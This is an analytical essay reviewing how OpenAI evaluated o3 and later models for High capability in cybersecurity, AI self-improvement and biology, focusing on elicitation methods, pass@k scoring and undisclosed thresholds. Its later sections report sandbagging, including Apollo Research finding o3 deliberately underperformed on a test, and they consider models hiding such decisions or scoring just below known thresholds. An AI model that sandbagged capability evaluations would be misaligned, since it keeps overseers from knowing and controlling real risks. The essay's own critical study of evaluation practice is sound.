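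OpenAI drew an explicit conclusion from these failures: "we thus do not consider them as posing a high autonomous operations risk". This is much closer to what Stein-Perlman wanted than anything in the biology section, because OpenAI names a result and says what it inferred from it. The statement comes close to a rule-out criterion, which is a stated result below which a developer treats a dangerous capability as absent. Stein-Perlman quoted OpenAI's reason in June but did not explain why it was inadequate, which is the main gap in his argument about cybersecurity.

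The test also does well on Righetti's two questions, whether the task is clearly easier than the dangerous one and whether the model clearly failed it. OpenAI set up the retailer's network so that a particular route through it would work, and wrote that the individual steps rely on known methods. A model that cannot do this is unlikely to succeed against the hardened targets in the definition of High. The failure was also clear, at least on the larger network, where OpenAI ran 30 trials under each condition. A model that fails all 30 probably has a true success rate below about 10% per trial (1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095).

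Success on the network would probably not have been enough on its own for a High rating. The network is easier than a hardened target, so failure on it helps rule High out, but a model could solve it and still fall short of the definition. OpenAI expected future models to do better on both scenarios and had begun to build harder ones, which suggests that it would have wanted more evidence before declaring a model High, though it did not say so. If o4-mini had completed its last step on the smaller network, OpenAI could no longer have written that neither model solved either scenario. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would then have changed its verdict or only its explanation.

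Anthropic had gone a little further in explaining one of its own sets of hacking challenges, in a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes in a footnote. It argued that a model that fails these challenges for lack of skill is unlikely to conduct autonomous operations or meaningfully help experts. Stein-Perlman still found Anthropic's overall reasoning on cybersecurity "very unclear", but the passage explains the link between the test and the danger specifically enough that a security specialist could dispute it.

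The larger weakness in OpenAI's reasoning is that the networks test only part of its definition of High, which also covers automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A model that can't plan a complete intrusion might still find exploitable flaws in real software faster than people can fix them. OpenAI's main evidence on that ability is the capture-the-flag score, for which it stated no threshold. Its conclusion about "autonomous operations" is therefore narrower than its finding that the models were not High in cybersecurity. Neither test measures how much a model would help a human attacker who stays in control, the possibility that worried Stein-Perlman when he read the definition.

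### What Pattern Labs found

Pattern Labs provided some evidence about human attackers by giving both models 36 challenges in evading detection, attacking simulated networks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Difficulty | Challenges | o3 solved | o4-mini solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Medium | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Hard | 4 | 0 | 0 |

On vulnerabilities, the skill that OpenAI's networks tested least, o3 had an average success rate of 29% and o4-mini 34%. Pattern Labs observed some strategic planning, but also cases in which the model treated a tactical setback as a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator".

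Four hard challenges are too few to establish much alone. A model that could solve a third of all such challenges would fail four in a row about one time in five ((2/3)^4 ≈ 0.20). OpenAI also does not explain what made a challenge hard or how "hard" relates to High, and it leaves the result out of its summary of the category. But this is an independent judgement about how much the model would help a human attacker, and it agrees with the failures on the simulated networks. Together, the judgement and those failures make OpenAI's cybersecurity verdict much easier to accept than its biology verdict, for which it reported no outside finding and no comparable failure.

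### AI self-improvement: what counts as performing poorly?

For self-improvement, OpenAI gave five tests, which range from interview questions to the reproduction of whole research papers.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer interview | Answer 97 multiple-choice and 18 coding questions based on OpenAI's own interviews | Near-perfect on coding for both models |
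| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 477 reported problems in existing software | 71% for the helpful-only version of o3 |
| OpenAI pull requests | Reproduce changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's code | o3 44%, o4-mini 39% |
| SWE-Lancer | Complete freelance software jobs worth $500,800 in total | o4-mini earned $56,375 for writing code and at most $14,250 for choosing between proposals |
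| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 AI research papers from scratch | o4-mini 24%, o1 23%, o3 18% |

OpenAI argued that the strong results come from tasks that are too small or too neatly specified to show High capability. It wrote that an interview question takes about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes a month to more than a year. SWE-bench Verified shows that the models can do well-specified coding tasks, but those are "much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant". The models perform poorly on more realistic or open-ended tests, "suggesting they lack the capabilities required for a High classification".

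PaperBench supports this. It divides its 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded items, and the best model earned less than a quarter of the credit. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, which is also far short of a research project. OpenAI does not explain why o3 scored five points below the older o1 on PaperBench despite being better at fixing software. The figures are for single attempts, a practice that Stein-Perlman criticised in AI research tests generally.

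The word "poorly" describes the pull request results less well. A pull request is a proposed change to a body of code. OpenAI took real ones from its own staff, returned the code to its earlier state, told the model what change to make, and checked the result with hidden tests. OpenAI said that it particularly wanted to measure the automation of a research engineer's job, and that this test tracks progress towards it. This is probably the closest of the five tests to the definition of High, and o3 scored 44% on it, the highest score OpenAI had recorded.

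The definition concerns how much the researchers benefit, which 44% doesn't establish, though it is poor compared with the employees who wrote the changes. An assistant that correctly completes nearly half of the changes assigned to it might save a research team a great deal of time, or very little if the researchers have to check everything to find the failures. OpenAI doesn't say which it believed. It gave no passing level for any of the five tests and no human score, so it could still describe a model as performing "poorly" if the next card reported 60%.

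OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in its deep research card, writing that the agent "still performs poorly" on tests of real research ability. In that card, however, OpenAI said that the SWE-bench Verified result raised the agent to Medium. After version 2 removed that level, a score of 71% no longer had any stated effect.

Stein-Perlman did not press this point against o3. His June critique named biology and cybersecurity as the areas where companies explained their results worst. He extended the complaint in July in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025), a review of an OpenAI agent that performed much like o3 on the company's tests. In a passage covering both cybersecurity and AI research, he wrote that it was "very unclear" what results would concern OpenAI. His earlier restraint seems reasonable, since the PaperBench scores make OpenAI's conclusion plausible even without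 a bar. That restraint also fits his view in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that models below this threshold are not frightening.

OpenAI could also have tested this definition far more directly than the biological one, because it employs the researchers whose work the definition describes. It could have compared how much they accomplish with a new model to how much they accomplished in 2024, or asked them whether the model was as useful as a good engineer, but none of the five tests does either.

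## The criticism that elicitation was thinly described

OpenAI's best evidence that o3 and o4-mini were below the High threshold was that neither model broke into the simulated networks alone or earned more than a quarter of the credit for reproducing research papers. These failures show a lack of ability only if the testers got the models to perform as well as they could. A model may be able to do a task and still score badly because it lacked a tool, gave up too early, or put its answer in the wrong format. Users often fix such problems after release, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

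OpenAI had run into this problem itself when it asked models to reproduce code changes by its own staff. The company suspected that o3-mini did badly because the model followed instructions poorly and used the wrong format to call its tools. On the simulated networks, older models did not always read the solution code properly, even when testers gave it to them. In either case, a low score is weak evidence of whether the model could program or hack.

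Stein-Perlman complained that companies elicit too little, and so underestimate their models, and that they publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. Anyone can check the complaint about disclosure by reading the o3 card. It is much harder to determine whether OpenAI underestimated o3, and Stein-Perlman admitted that public information did not allow a systematic analysis.

### What OpenAI disclosed

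OpenAI set itself a demanding standard for elicitation in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It says it intends its tests to approximate the full capability that the attacker it has in mind could extract. That means using the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps).

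In the o3 card, OpenAI gives one general sentence on how it met this standard, writing that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant". Readers have to gather the rest from the descriptions of individual tests. The table lists what the card's text covers.

| Condition | What OpenAI describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
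| Version of the model | Launch candidates, plus helpful-only versions in biology, on the simulated networks and on SWE-bench Verified | How often the helpful-only versions still refused; any training in a particular subject |
| Attempts | 16 runs per capture-the-flag challenge, scored as pass@12; 30 or 16 runs per network, scored as pass@12 unless the model had solution code; an average of four tries on SWE-bench Verified; one attempt on SWE-Lancer and PaperBench | The number of attempts in biology, on the interview questions and on the pull requests |
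| Tools and scaffolds | A Linux computer with common hacking tools; an internal scaffold for editing and debugging on SWE-bench Verified; command-line tools and Python for the pull requests | How the scaffolds work, which alternatives OpenAI tried, and how much each helped; the scaffolds for SWE-Lancer and PaperBench |
| Browsing | Some results with browsing in biology and on the networks; none for capture the flag, PaperBench or the pull requests | How the browsing tool worked |
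| Effort and length | High reasoning effort on SWE-Lancer and PaperBench | The effort setting on the other tests; limits on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), steps or time |
| Prompts | The kinds of hint and code that models received on the networks | The wording, and how many versions OpenAI tried |

OpenAI deserves credit for reporting helpful-only results. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should report results both with and without safety measures. They judged OpenAI's reporting on o1 the most transparent of any they compared, and OpenAI kept up the practice for o3 in biology. Their own experiment shows why outsiders depend on the developer for such results. They had no access to models without safety measures, so they had to use chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals.

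Another tester would need most of the missing details, such as the token limit, to repeat the work. OpenAI attributed the models' improvement on capture the flag partly to their ability to use long rollouts (complete runs at a task), and it listed "longer rollouts" among the things that might reveal more ability. If longer runs help, the score depends partly on where OpenAI cut them off, which the text does not say. It is hard to see how publishing a token limit would help an attacker, though publishing the prompts for a biology test conceivably might.

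The omission about scaffolds matters for a similar reason. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI switched from a public scaffold to an internal one on SWE-bench Verified, so it evidently thought the choice was worth some effort. It does not say how much the new scaffold raised scores, or whether it put similar work into scaffolds for the hacking tests.

### One attempt or twelve

The number of attempts can change a score more than most differences between models do. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a certain task on each independent attempt. Its expected score on that task is 10% at pass@1 but 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72% at pass@12, because it misses the task only if all 12 attempts fail.

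Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. In practice, he argued, a user often gets many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. He also endorsed an argument Anthropic had once made for counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries. Anthropic expected that developers could easily get a model that succeeds 10% of the time to succeed far more often.

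His argument from practice holds only where the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to recover a flag can tell at once whether it is right, so pass@12 is a fair measure for capture the flag. A researcher with several versions of a code change has to review them all, and may pick a bad one. OpenAI gave a similar reason for using pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, saying that the model, like a real engineer, must make its change without knowing the tests in advance. But this reasoning doesn't answer Anthropic's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone picking out the good attempt.

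OpenAI does not state how many attempts o3 had at each pull request when it scored 44%. If it had only one, three attempts would have given a score between 44% and 82%. The score would stay at 44% if o3 always solved the same pull requests and always failed the rest, and it would reach 82% if every pull request were equally hard for o3 and the attempts were independent (1 − 0.56^3 ≈ 0.82). An assistant near the top of that range could be considerably more useful to OpenAI's researchers, provided they could quickly tell which version worked.

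The objection does not apply to cybersecurity, because OpenAI scored the hacking challenges generously. o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges when given 12 attempts at each. Its single-attempt rate could have been anywhere from about 7%, if all the challenges were equally hard, to 59%.

Even here the description is ambiguous. OpenAI writes that it ran each challenge 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". This may mean that it chose the most successful 12 of the 16 runs. One success in any of the 16 runs would then count, and a task with a 10% success rate per run would score about 81% (1 − 0.9^16) instead of 72% (1 − 0.9^12). The phrase may also mean that OpenAI tried several set-ups and reported the best one.

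Single attempts make more sense in biology. Two of the four tests are multiple choice, where repeated tries would reward guessing. A novice also often couldn't tell which of 12 confident answers was correct. The case for single attempts is less clear for the open-ended troubleshooting questions, because a novice could try each suggested repair in turn, though this would take time and materials.

### What better testing did to other developers' scores

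Stein-Perlman supported his criticism with cases from other companies. Meta ran cybersecurity tests on its models and concluded from the low scores that the models were not dangerous. Other researchers then redid the tests with better elicitation, letting the model reason step by step and use tools. On one set of tests, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, but later recalculated it to allow multiple attempts and got about 0.72.

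His third case was Anthropic, which scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. Anthropic scored its next model, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, a gain of only 0.03, compared with the gap of 0.30 between the two testers' results for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman presumed Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason for the difference.

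He called these examples "cherry-picked", and none of them involves o3. They show how large such an error can be, but they don't show that OpenAI made one. Meta's mistake seems especially unlikely here, since OpenAI built o3 to reason step by step and gave it tools for the hacking tests. A rescoring like Google DeepMind's could still matter for o3, but mainly on the AI research tests.

Stein-Perlman wrote that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, although Meta's reasoning had been "totally wrong". A developer can therefore reach the right conclusion from tests that do not support it, so a flaw in OpenAI's elicitation would not by itself show that o3 had High capability.

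### o3's low score on PaperBench

One result in the card looks odd enough to suggest an elicitation problem. On PaperBench, o3 scored five points below the older o1 and six below the smaller o4-mini, though it had beaten o4-mini on the capture-the-flag challenges and the pull requests. If o3 was the more capable model, PaperBench may have understated its ability, perhaps because the scaffold suited it badly or because o3 stopped work too soon.

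Chance could also explain the result. OpenAI reported one attempt at each of 20 papers, and its card warns that the SWE-Lancer scores, also from single attempts, may vary significantly between runs. If a model's score on any one paper varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, the average over 20 papers has a standard error of about 3.4 points (15/√20), and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 4.7. A gap of five or six points could then easily arise by chance. The 15-point figure is only an assumption, as OpenAI does not give one in the text.

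Or o3 may really have been worse at this kind of work. Reproducing a paper takes sustained planning across a large project, which a model good at repairing software may still lack. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Even if better elicitation had brought o3 level with o4-mini, o3 would still have earned less than a quarter of the credit. OpenAI's conclusion would be in doubt only if the test had missed far more ability than the comparison with the other two models suggests.

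### Training a model for the dangerous task

Besides using prompts and scaffolds, testers can train the model on the kind of task they want to measure. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued for this in 2025 in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wanted developers to train and test task-specific versions, such as one specialised in designing novel bioweapons, to find out how capable someone could make a model. He thought companies that skip this step underestimate the risks. A helpful-only model does not meet his demand, because its training is meant to stop it refusing rather than to teach it biology.

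Adler called OpenAI's vision "truly laudable" and wrote that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, but he could not tell from its public reports whether it was carrying them out. The first version of the Preparedness Framework included them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a procedure in which OpenAI would fine-tune a model for dangerous capabilities and then test that model with and without safety measures. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning in version 2's elicitation standard only as an example of what it should do when it plans to release a model's weights, and it did not release o3's weights.

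Adler noticed the change and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see the framework updated (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that he thought people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary, but that OpenAI should have been clearer about dropping the commitment.

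The "custom post-training" that OpenAI mentions in the o3 card could include training in a particular subject, but the only example the card gives is the helpful-only model. OpenAI had already tested one specialised model related to o3, deep research, but had optimised it for web browsing, not for biology or hacking.

Four months later, OpenAI did carry out the kind of training Adler wanted, on gpt-oss-120b, the model whose weights it published. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) called it a "key flaw" of earlier evaluations that they studied only the released version of a model. OpenAI assembled tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges. It left out AI self-improvement, where it thought such training was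 unlikely to add much. METR (2025) reviewed the method after OpenAI gave it an early draft with preliminary results. This shows that a developer can describe its elicitation in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for doing less elicitation with o3. Anyone can retrain gpt-oss-120b, but o3's users did not have its weights, and the framework matches elicitation to the access an attacker is likely to have. Under the framework, letting customers fine-tune a model later could require a new assessment. The argument weakens if someone steals the weights, a possibility Bowen and colleagues give as a reason to measure what a model can do without its safeguards.

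Subject-specific training would also have been a useful test of o3, even if nobody outside OpenAI could ever retrain it. OpenAI believed that its models were on the cusp of High in biology. If a little training had been enough to push o3 over the threshold, OpenAI would have had reason to doubt that its ordinary tests had found the model's limit. A commenter on Adler's post, who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning colleagues then that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. That seems too harsh, because weak elicitation undermines only the reassurance that people take from low scores. A high score is informative however the testers obtained it, and o3's biology scores worried critics without any special training.

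### Whether a lower bound can support "not High"

OpenAI wrote in the system card that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and that more prompting, further fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers had seen. It added that better elicitation could "substantially increase" scores on capture the flag and SWE-Lancer.

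This is candid, but a lower bound can't by itself support the finding of "not High". Even if the best score OpenAI obtained is below the High threshold, the best realistic elicitation could still produce a score above it. OpenAI also needs a limit on how much further elicitation could add to the score. The finding holds if the obtained score plus that limit is below the threshold, but the card gives neither the limit nor the threshold.

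How much this matters depends on how far the model was from the threshold. Hints alone were not enough for any model to solve the larger simulated network, so better elicitation would have had to make a very large difference. On PaperBench, o3 and o4-mini were also far from the threshold. In biology the margin may have been small. If the threshold on ProtocolQA was the experts' consensus score of 54%, which is only a guess, the best version of o3 was at most 12 points short. Giving the launch version a browser added 7 points on the tacit-knowledge test. The best ProtocolQA result already included browsing, but a 7-point gain from another source would have brought o3 to the threshold if it had started at 47% or above.

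Every capability test gives a lower bound, so it would be unfair to reject OpenAI's finding for that reason alone. No developer can try every prompt and scaffold, and anyone who demanded proof of a ceiling would never accept that a model was below High. OpenAI writes in the framework that it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, and reassesses as techniques improve. It could account for the uncertainty by setting its indicative thresholds well below the level it fears, so that a model could gain several points from better elicitation and still not be dangerous. A low score would then support "not High" quite well. But OpenAI does not say in the card whether it left such a margin for o3, or how large it was. A sentence on how much its various elicitation methods had moved the scores would have given readers a rough idea of G.

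The problem is harder if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, because more attempts and better tools may not help. METR did not notice anything in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but OpenAI adds in its summary of METR's work that sandbagging would not necessarily be detectable in those outputs. Apollo Research reported that o3 showed this behaviour in Apollo's sandbagging test even when the instructions gave it no goal.

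Under OpenAI's framework, the response to sandbagging is either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model could have scored. The finding of "not High" needs this kind of figure, and the card does not give one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that such an estimate would be safe to rely on. He argued that if a model might be sandbagging, its developer does not know the actual level of risk, and he worried that the upper bound would be too low exactly when it mattered. He was writing about the policy in general and did not claim that o3 had held back on the biology or hacking tests.

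OpenAI was better placed than outsiders to check for deliberate underperformance, because METR's findings suggested that reliable detection would probably require analysis of a model's internal reasoning. In April 2026 OpenAI added results on o3's chain of thought to the web edition of the card. o3 rarely managed to comply when users told it how to shape its reasoning, and its success rate approached 1% for longer chains. A model with so little control over its reasoning would probably struggle to keep a decision to underperform out of it. The original card does not report that anyone looked for such decisions in the reasoning from OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests.

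## OpenAI's case for judging the evidence as a whole

OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that test results inform a determination, which also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". On this view, printing a cutoff beside each score in the o3 card would have misled readers about how the Safety Advisory Group decides.

The clause covers only the determination that a model *has* reached a threshold. OpenAI addresses the opposite finding separately, writing that the group may conclude a model is below High if its automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds. The list of options is open-ended, so the group could presumably also conclude that a model is below High even if its scores had crossed an indicative threshold. But OpenAI's wording more clearly supports using judgement cautiously, to call a model High when its scores fall short.

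### Why OpenAI does not treat a score as a verdict

OpenAI says it wants tests with high precision and high recall, meaning tests that rarely flag a harmless model and rarely miss a dangerous one. The tests in the o3 card could make both kinds of error. OpenAI reported in the card that o4-mini did badly at choosing between freelancers' proposals because it did not submit its answers in the required format, so its low score was poor evidence of its ability.

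The ProtocolQA result may have been wrong in the other direction. In April, the helpful-only o3 with browsing reached the median expert's score of 42%. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, OpenAI blocked certain websites during the test, used a classifier to flag cheating, and reviewed every flagged run by hand. Every model it reported on in that card scored below the median expert. OpenAI does not state in the text whether it retested the same version of o3. Still, if it had set the threshold for High at the median in April, o3 might have met it by finding answers online.

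The tests can also be faulty. In July 2025 OpenAI corrected several problems in SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance software jobs, that had distorted the reported earnings. The original text quoted earnings of $56,375 for o4-mini, and the corrected text quotes $86,100 for o3. OpenAI had also found incorrect grading in part of its pull request test, and estimated that the fix might add one to five points to older models' scores. A fixed cutoff on either test would have relied on these faulty scores.

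OpenAI also gives a practical reason. It writes in the framework that it now releases models more often and so needs automated tests that can keep up, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check that those tests are still valid. The automated tests are proxies that the company checks only periodically, so it would be odd to base a release decision on their results without anyone interpreting them.

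Fixed numerical thresholds are even harder to maintain because the tests that suit them best, benchmarks, are also the ones that need new thresholds soonest. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that software can grade, and Ho and Berg, in their study for Epoch AI, counted about half of OpenAI's biorisk evaluations as benchmarks. They valued benchmarks as the only evaluations that people can easily compare across companies and over time, but found that models quickly reach the top scores.

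OpenAI gave its most candid explanation in a June 2025 post on preparing for future capabilities in biology, where it wrote that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways" and cannot definitively predict misuse. This is in tension with the framework, in which OpenAI says it tracks a capability only if it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. But the post describes the problem fairly. If nobody knows how much a correct answer about a failed protocol helps a novice, a cutoff of 54% suggests more precision than current knowledge supports.

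These are good reasons not to apply a cutoff mechanically, but they do not explain how the group weighed o3's results. A committee can discount almost any high score by citing contamination, saturation or untested assumptions. Outsiders can judge whether it did so carefully or for convenience only if it says which results it discounted and why.

### Would a published bar do harm?

OpenAI also defended some secrecy in the June post, saying it was withholding sensitive details that could help bad actors get around its safeguards. The post did not mention thresholds, and knowing them would be of little use to an attacker who can already read the model's scores on the same tests.

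A better argument for secrecy, which OpenAI does not make in the framework or the June post, is that publishing a threshold encourages developers to game it. A developer knows its own threshold either way, so publication gives it no new means of training a model towards or away from it, but could strengthen the motive. A company that has announced that 63% means High has a reason to prefer 62%, and could get it by testing a little less thoroughly. That is a reason to disclose elicitation methods along with the threshold. If the threshold is private, however, a company can move it without anyone noticing.

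Models also learn from text on the web, so a future model might read about a threshold and deliberately score below it. This concern has some basis because Apollo Research had seen o3 underperform on purpose in a test designed to detect this. But a model would have to estimate its own score well enough to finish just below the threshold, and a model capable of that could do much the same without knowing the exact threshold, by deliberately answering badly.

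### Replies from OpenAI

The June post appeared nine days after Stein-Perlman published his main critique, but it is not a reply to him. OpenAI mentions neither the critique nor the missing thresholds, and says only that o3 and other current models "remain below the High capability threshold". Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) carried comments from OpenAI executives on the same day, but these were about future models. OpenAI does concede part of Stein-Perlman's case in the post. He had complained that the company said nothing about how it translated scores into uplift, and it now acknowledged that the translation depended on assumptions it could hardly test.

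OpenAI took a separate step towards transparency in May 2025 by opening its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it publishes safety results and updates them after a model's release. The hub covers harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), hallucinations, and whether a model follows the right instructions when instructions conflict. These are the everyday product tests from the first part of a system card. The hub does not cover the Preparedness tests, so it does not address the objections about thresholds and elicitation.

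### Judgement with its reasons written down

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman wanted the companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". He did not ask OpenAI to replace judgement with a formula, and he allowed that some of the companies' puzzling choices might be justified, "or at least better than the published summary suggests".

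For o3, OpenAI could have met the request in a paragraph. For example, it might have said that it gave the virology test little weight because even GPT-4o beat the human average, that it relied mainly on ProtocolQA, and that it would have commissioned a laboratory study if a version of o3 without browsing had outscored the median expert. The Safety Advisory Group would still have had its discretion, and biologists would have had three specific claims to dispute.

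The material for such a paragraph should already exist. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and it lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. OpenAI could publish a version of that summary with some editing and no new research.

Saying what would have changed the decision is harder than Stein-Perlman suggests. A group that weighs four or five tests together may have no single score that would change its view, and it cannot list every combination in advance. But it can state necessary conditions, such as a test that a model must pass before anyone would consider it High. It can also explain how it interprets each test. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it said one set of biology questions was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger.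 Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not mention this for Claude 4 and reported only that its models were below the threshold. He could catch the change only because Anthropic had published its earlier interpretation.

### A number in biology

Four months after releasing o3, OpenAI published a threshold of the kind its critics had wanted. The GPT-5 system card introduced TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find realistic mistakes in laboratory procedures. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each protocol, for a total of 156. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI says it uses the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold".

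If OpenAI applied the same percentile to the older tacit-knowledge test, the indicative threshold for that test was 63%, and o3 had crossed it. The two cards don't confirm that OpenAI did this, and crossing one indicative threshold would not have been enough to rate o3 High.

OpenAI did not base its GPT-5 decision on the new number either. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, as it had recently treated ChatGPT agent, although it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices and that the model "remains on the cusp". Its main stated reason was to prepare the organisation for later, more capable updates. Every model also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, so judging the evidence as a whole clearly led to more caution than the scores required. The decision also shows that OpenAI could publish a threshold and still use its judgement.

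The virology test shows how quickly a published number can become obsolete. OpenAI reported in the same card that SecureBio had made the test harder by changing the questions so that each could have several correct answers. The human score used for comparison went from an average of 40% in April to a median of 22.1% among specialists. Anyone using 40% as a bar would have had to replace it within four months. This would be inconvenient, but every major model comes with a new card anyway.

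OpenAI later published a rule for interpreting scores as well. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding agent released in February, says that OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals do not hide ability. Counting them this way can change the outcome of a test. In November 2025 an earlier agent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 77% on the tacit-knowledge test, just short of the experts' consensus of 80%. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) notes that the model passes the consensus if refusals count as successes.

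### A reason replaced, then a rule, in cybersecurity

The o3 card left open whether OpenAI would change its verdict once a model solved one of the simulated networks without being given code. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's smaller reasoning model had solved the easier network twice without help and was the first model to solve the online retailer's network with hints alone. OpenAI kept its verdict but changed its explanation. It wrote that the easier network demands only light goal-directed behaviour and that the model needed considerable help with the rest, so the results did not meet "the bar for establishing significant cyber risk".

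That explanation is reasonable, since neither network resembles a well-defended target. But it means that OpenAI would not have rated the models High even if they had succeeded where it reported in April that they failed. A reader who assumed otherwise would have expected a different rating for GPT-5.

OpenAI came closer to stating a criterion in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card in November. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills. It matched a test to each skill and used the same scheme for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

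| Skill | Test | Limitation that OpenAI acknowledges | GPT-5.3-Codex compared with GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced, operationally relevant exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Covers isolated skills and attack paths scripted in advance | No material change |
| Consistency, so that an attacker can scale up or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, a public test using real flaws in web applications | Leaves out flaws in operating systems, which matter more widely | 90% against 87% |
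| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, the simulated networks | Has no active defenders and less clutter than a real network | Crosses OpenAI's threshold, though some scenarios remain unsolved |

OpenAI called excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fails any one of them is below High. Righetti had applied the same form of reasoning to biology in 2024. The o3 card lacked this argument, which OpenAI published seven months after releasing o3. By that reasoning, o3's 59% on professional hacking challenges could not have made it High, because the model failed on the simulated networks.

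The scheme also explains how models could do very well on one test without changing the verdict. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's capture-the-flag results rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, yet OpenAI rated the later model below High. (OpenAI had revised its set of challenges in July, so these figures are not comparable with o3's 59%.) OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* also rated the next agent below High, and predicted that models would soon cross the threshold.

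GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but the model had met all of its "canary thresholds", so the company could not rule High out and would apply the safeguards. OpenAI had set a different burden of proof for o3, which it released without High safeguards although it never showed that the strong biology results were harmless. In March 2026, OpenAI applied the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

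Even with a rule this explicit, small differences can matter a great deal. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the "operational consistency required for High", and it uses CVE-Bench to test consistency. If that test decided the classification, the threshold lay above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models were about three successful runs apart out of 102. If the runs were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points (√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13)/102) ≈ 0.045), which is larger than the gap. The group also considered other evidence, and the simulated networks may have mattered more. Still, a result this close is a good reason to have people review the scores and to tell readers how they did it.

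### More detail on elicitation

The GPT-5 card repeats April's general statement about elicitation almost exactly, including the list of methods and the warning that the results are a lower bound. But OpenAI's descriptions of individual tests became more informative. OpenAI stated that it ran every Preparedness test at the model's maximum verbosity, which was higher than any setting available to customers. For CVE-Bench, it later specified the type of prompt, the number of runs, and that the model could not see the applications' source code.

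Details such as the number of runs can change the result. In April OpenAI ran each model 16 times on the easier simulated network. In July ChatGPT agent failed all 16 of its runs on that network, but succeeded once when OpenAI raised the number to 30. A model with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time ((29/30)^16 ≈ 0.58). OpenAI also ran o3 on the expanded set of five networks and reported that it did about as well as before, which makes the cybersecurity verdict on o3 somewhat more secure.

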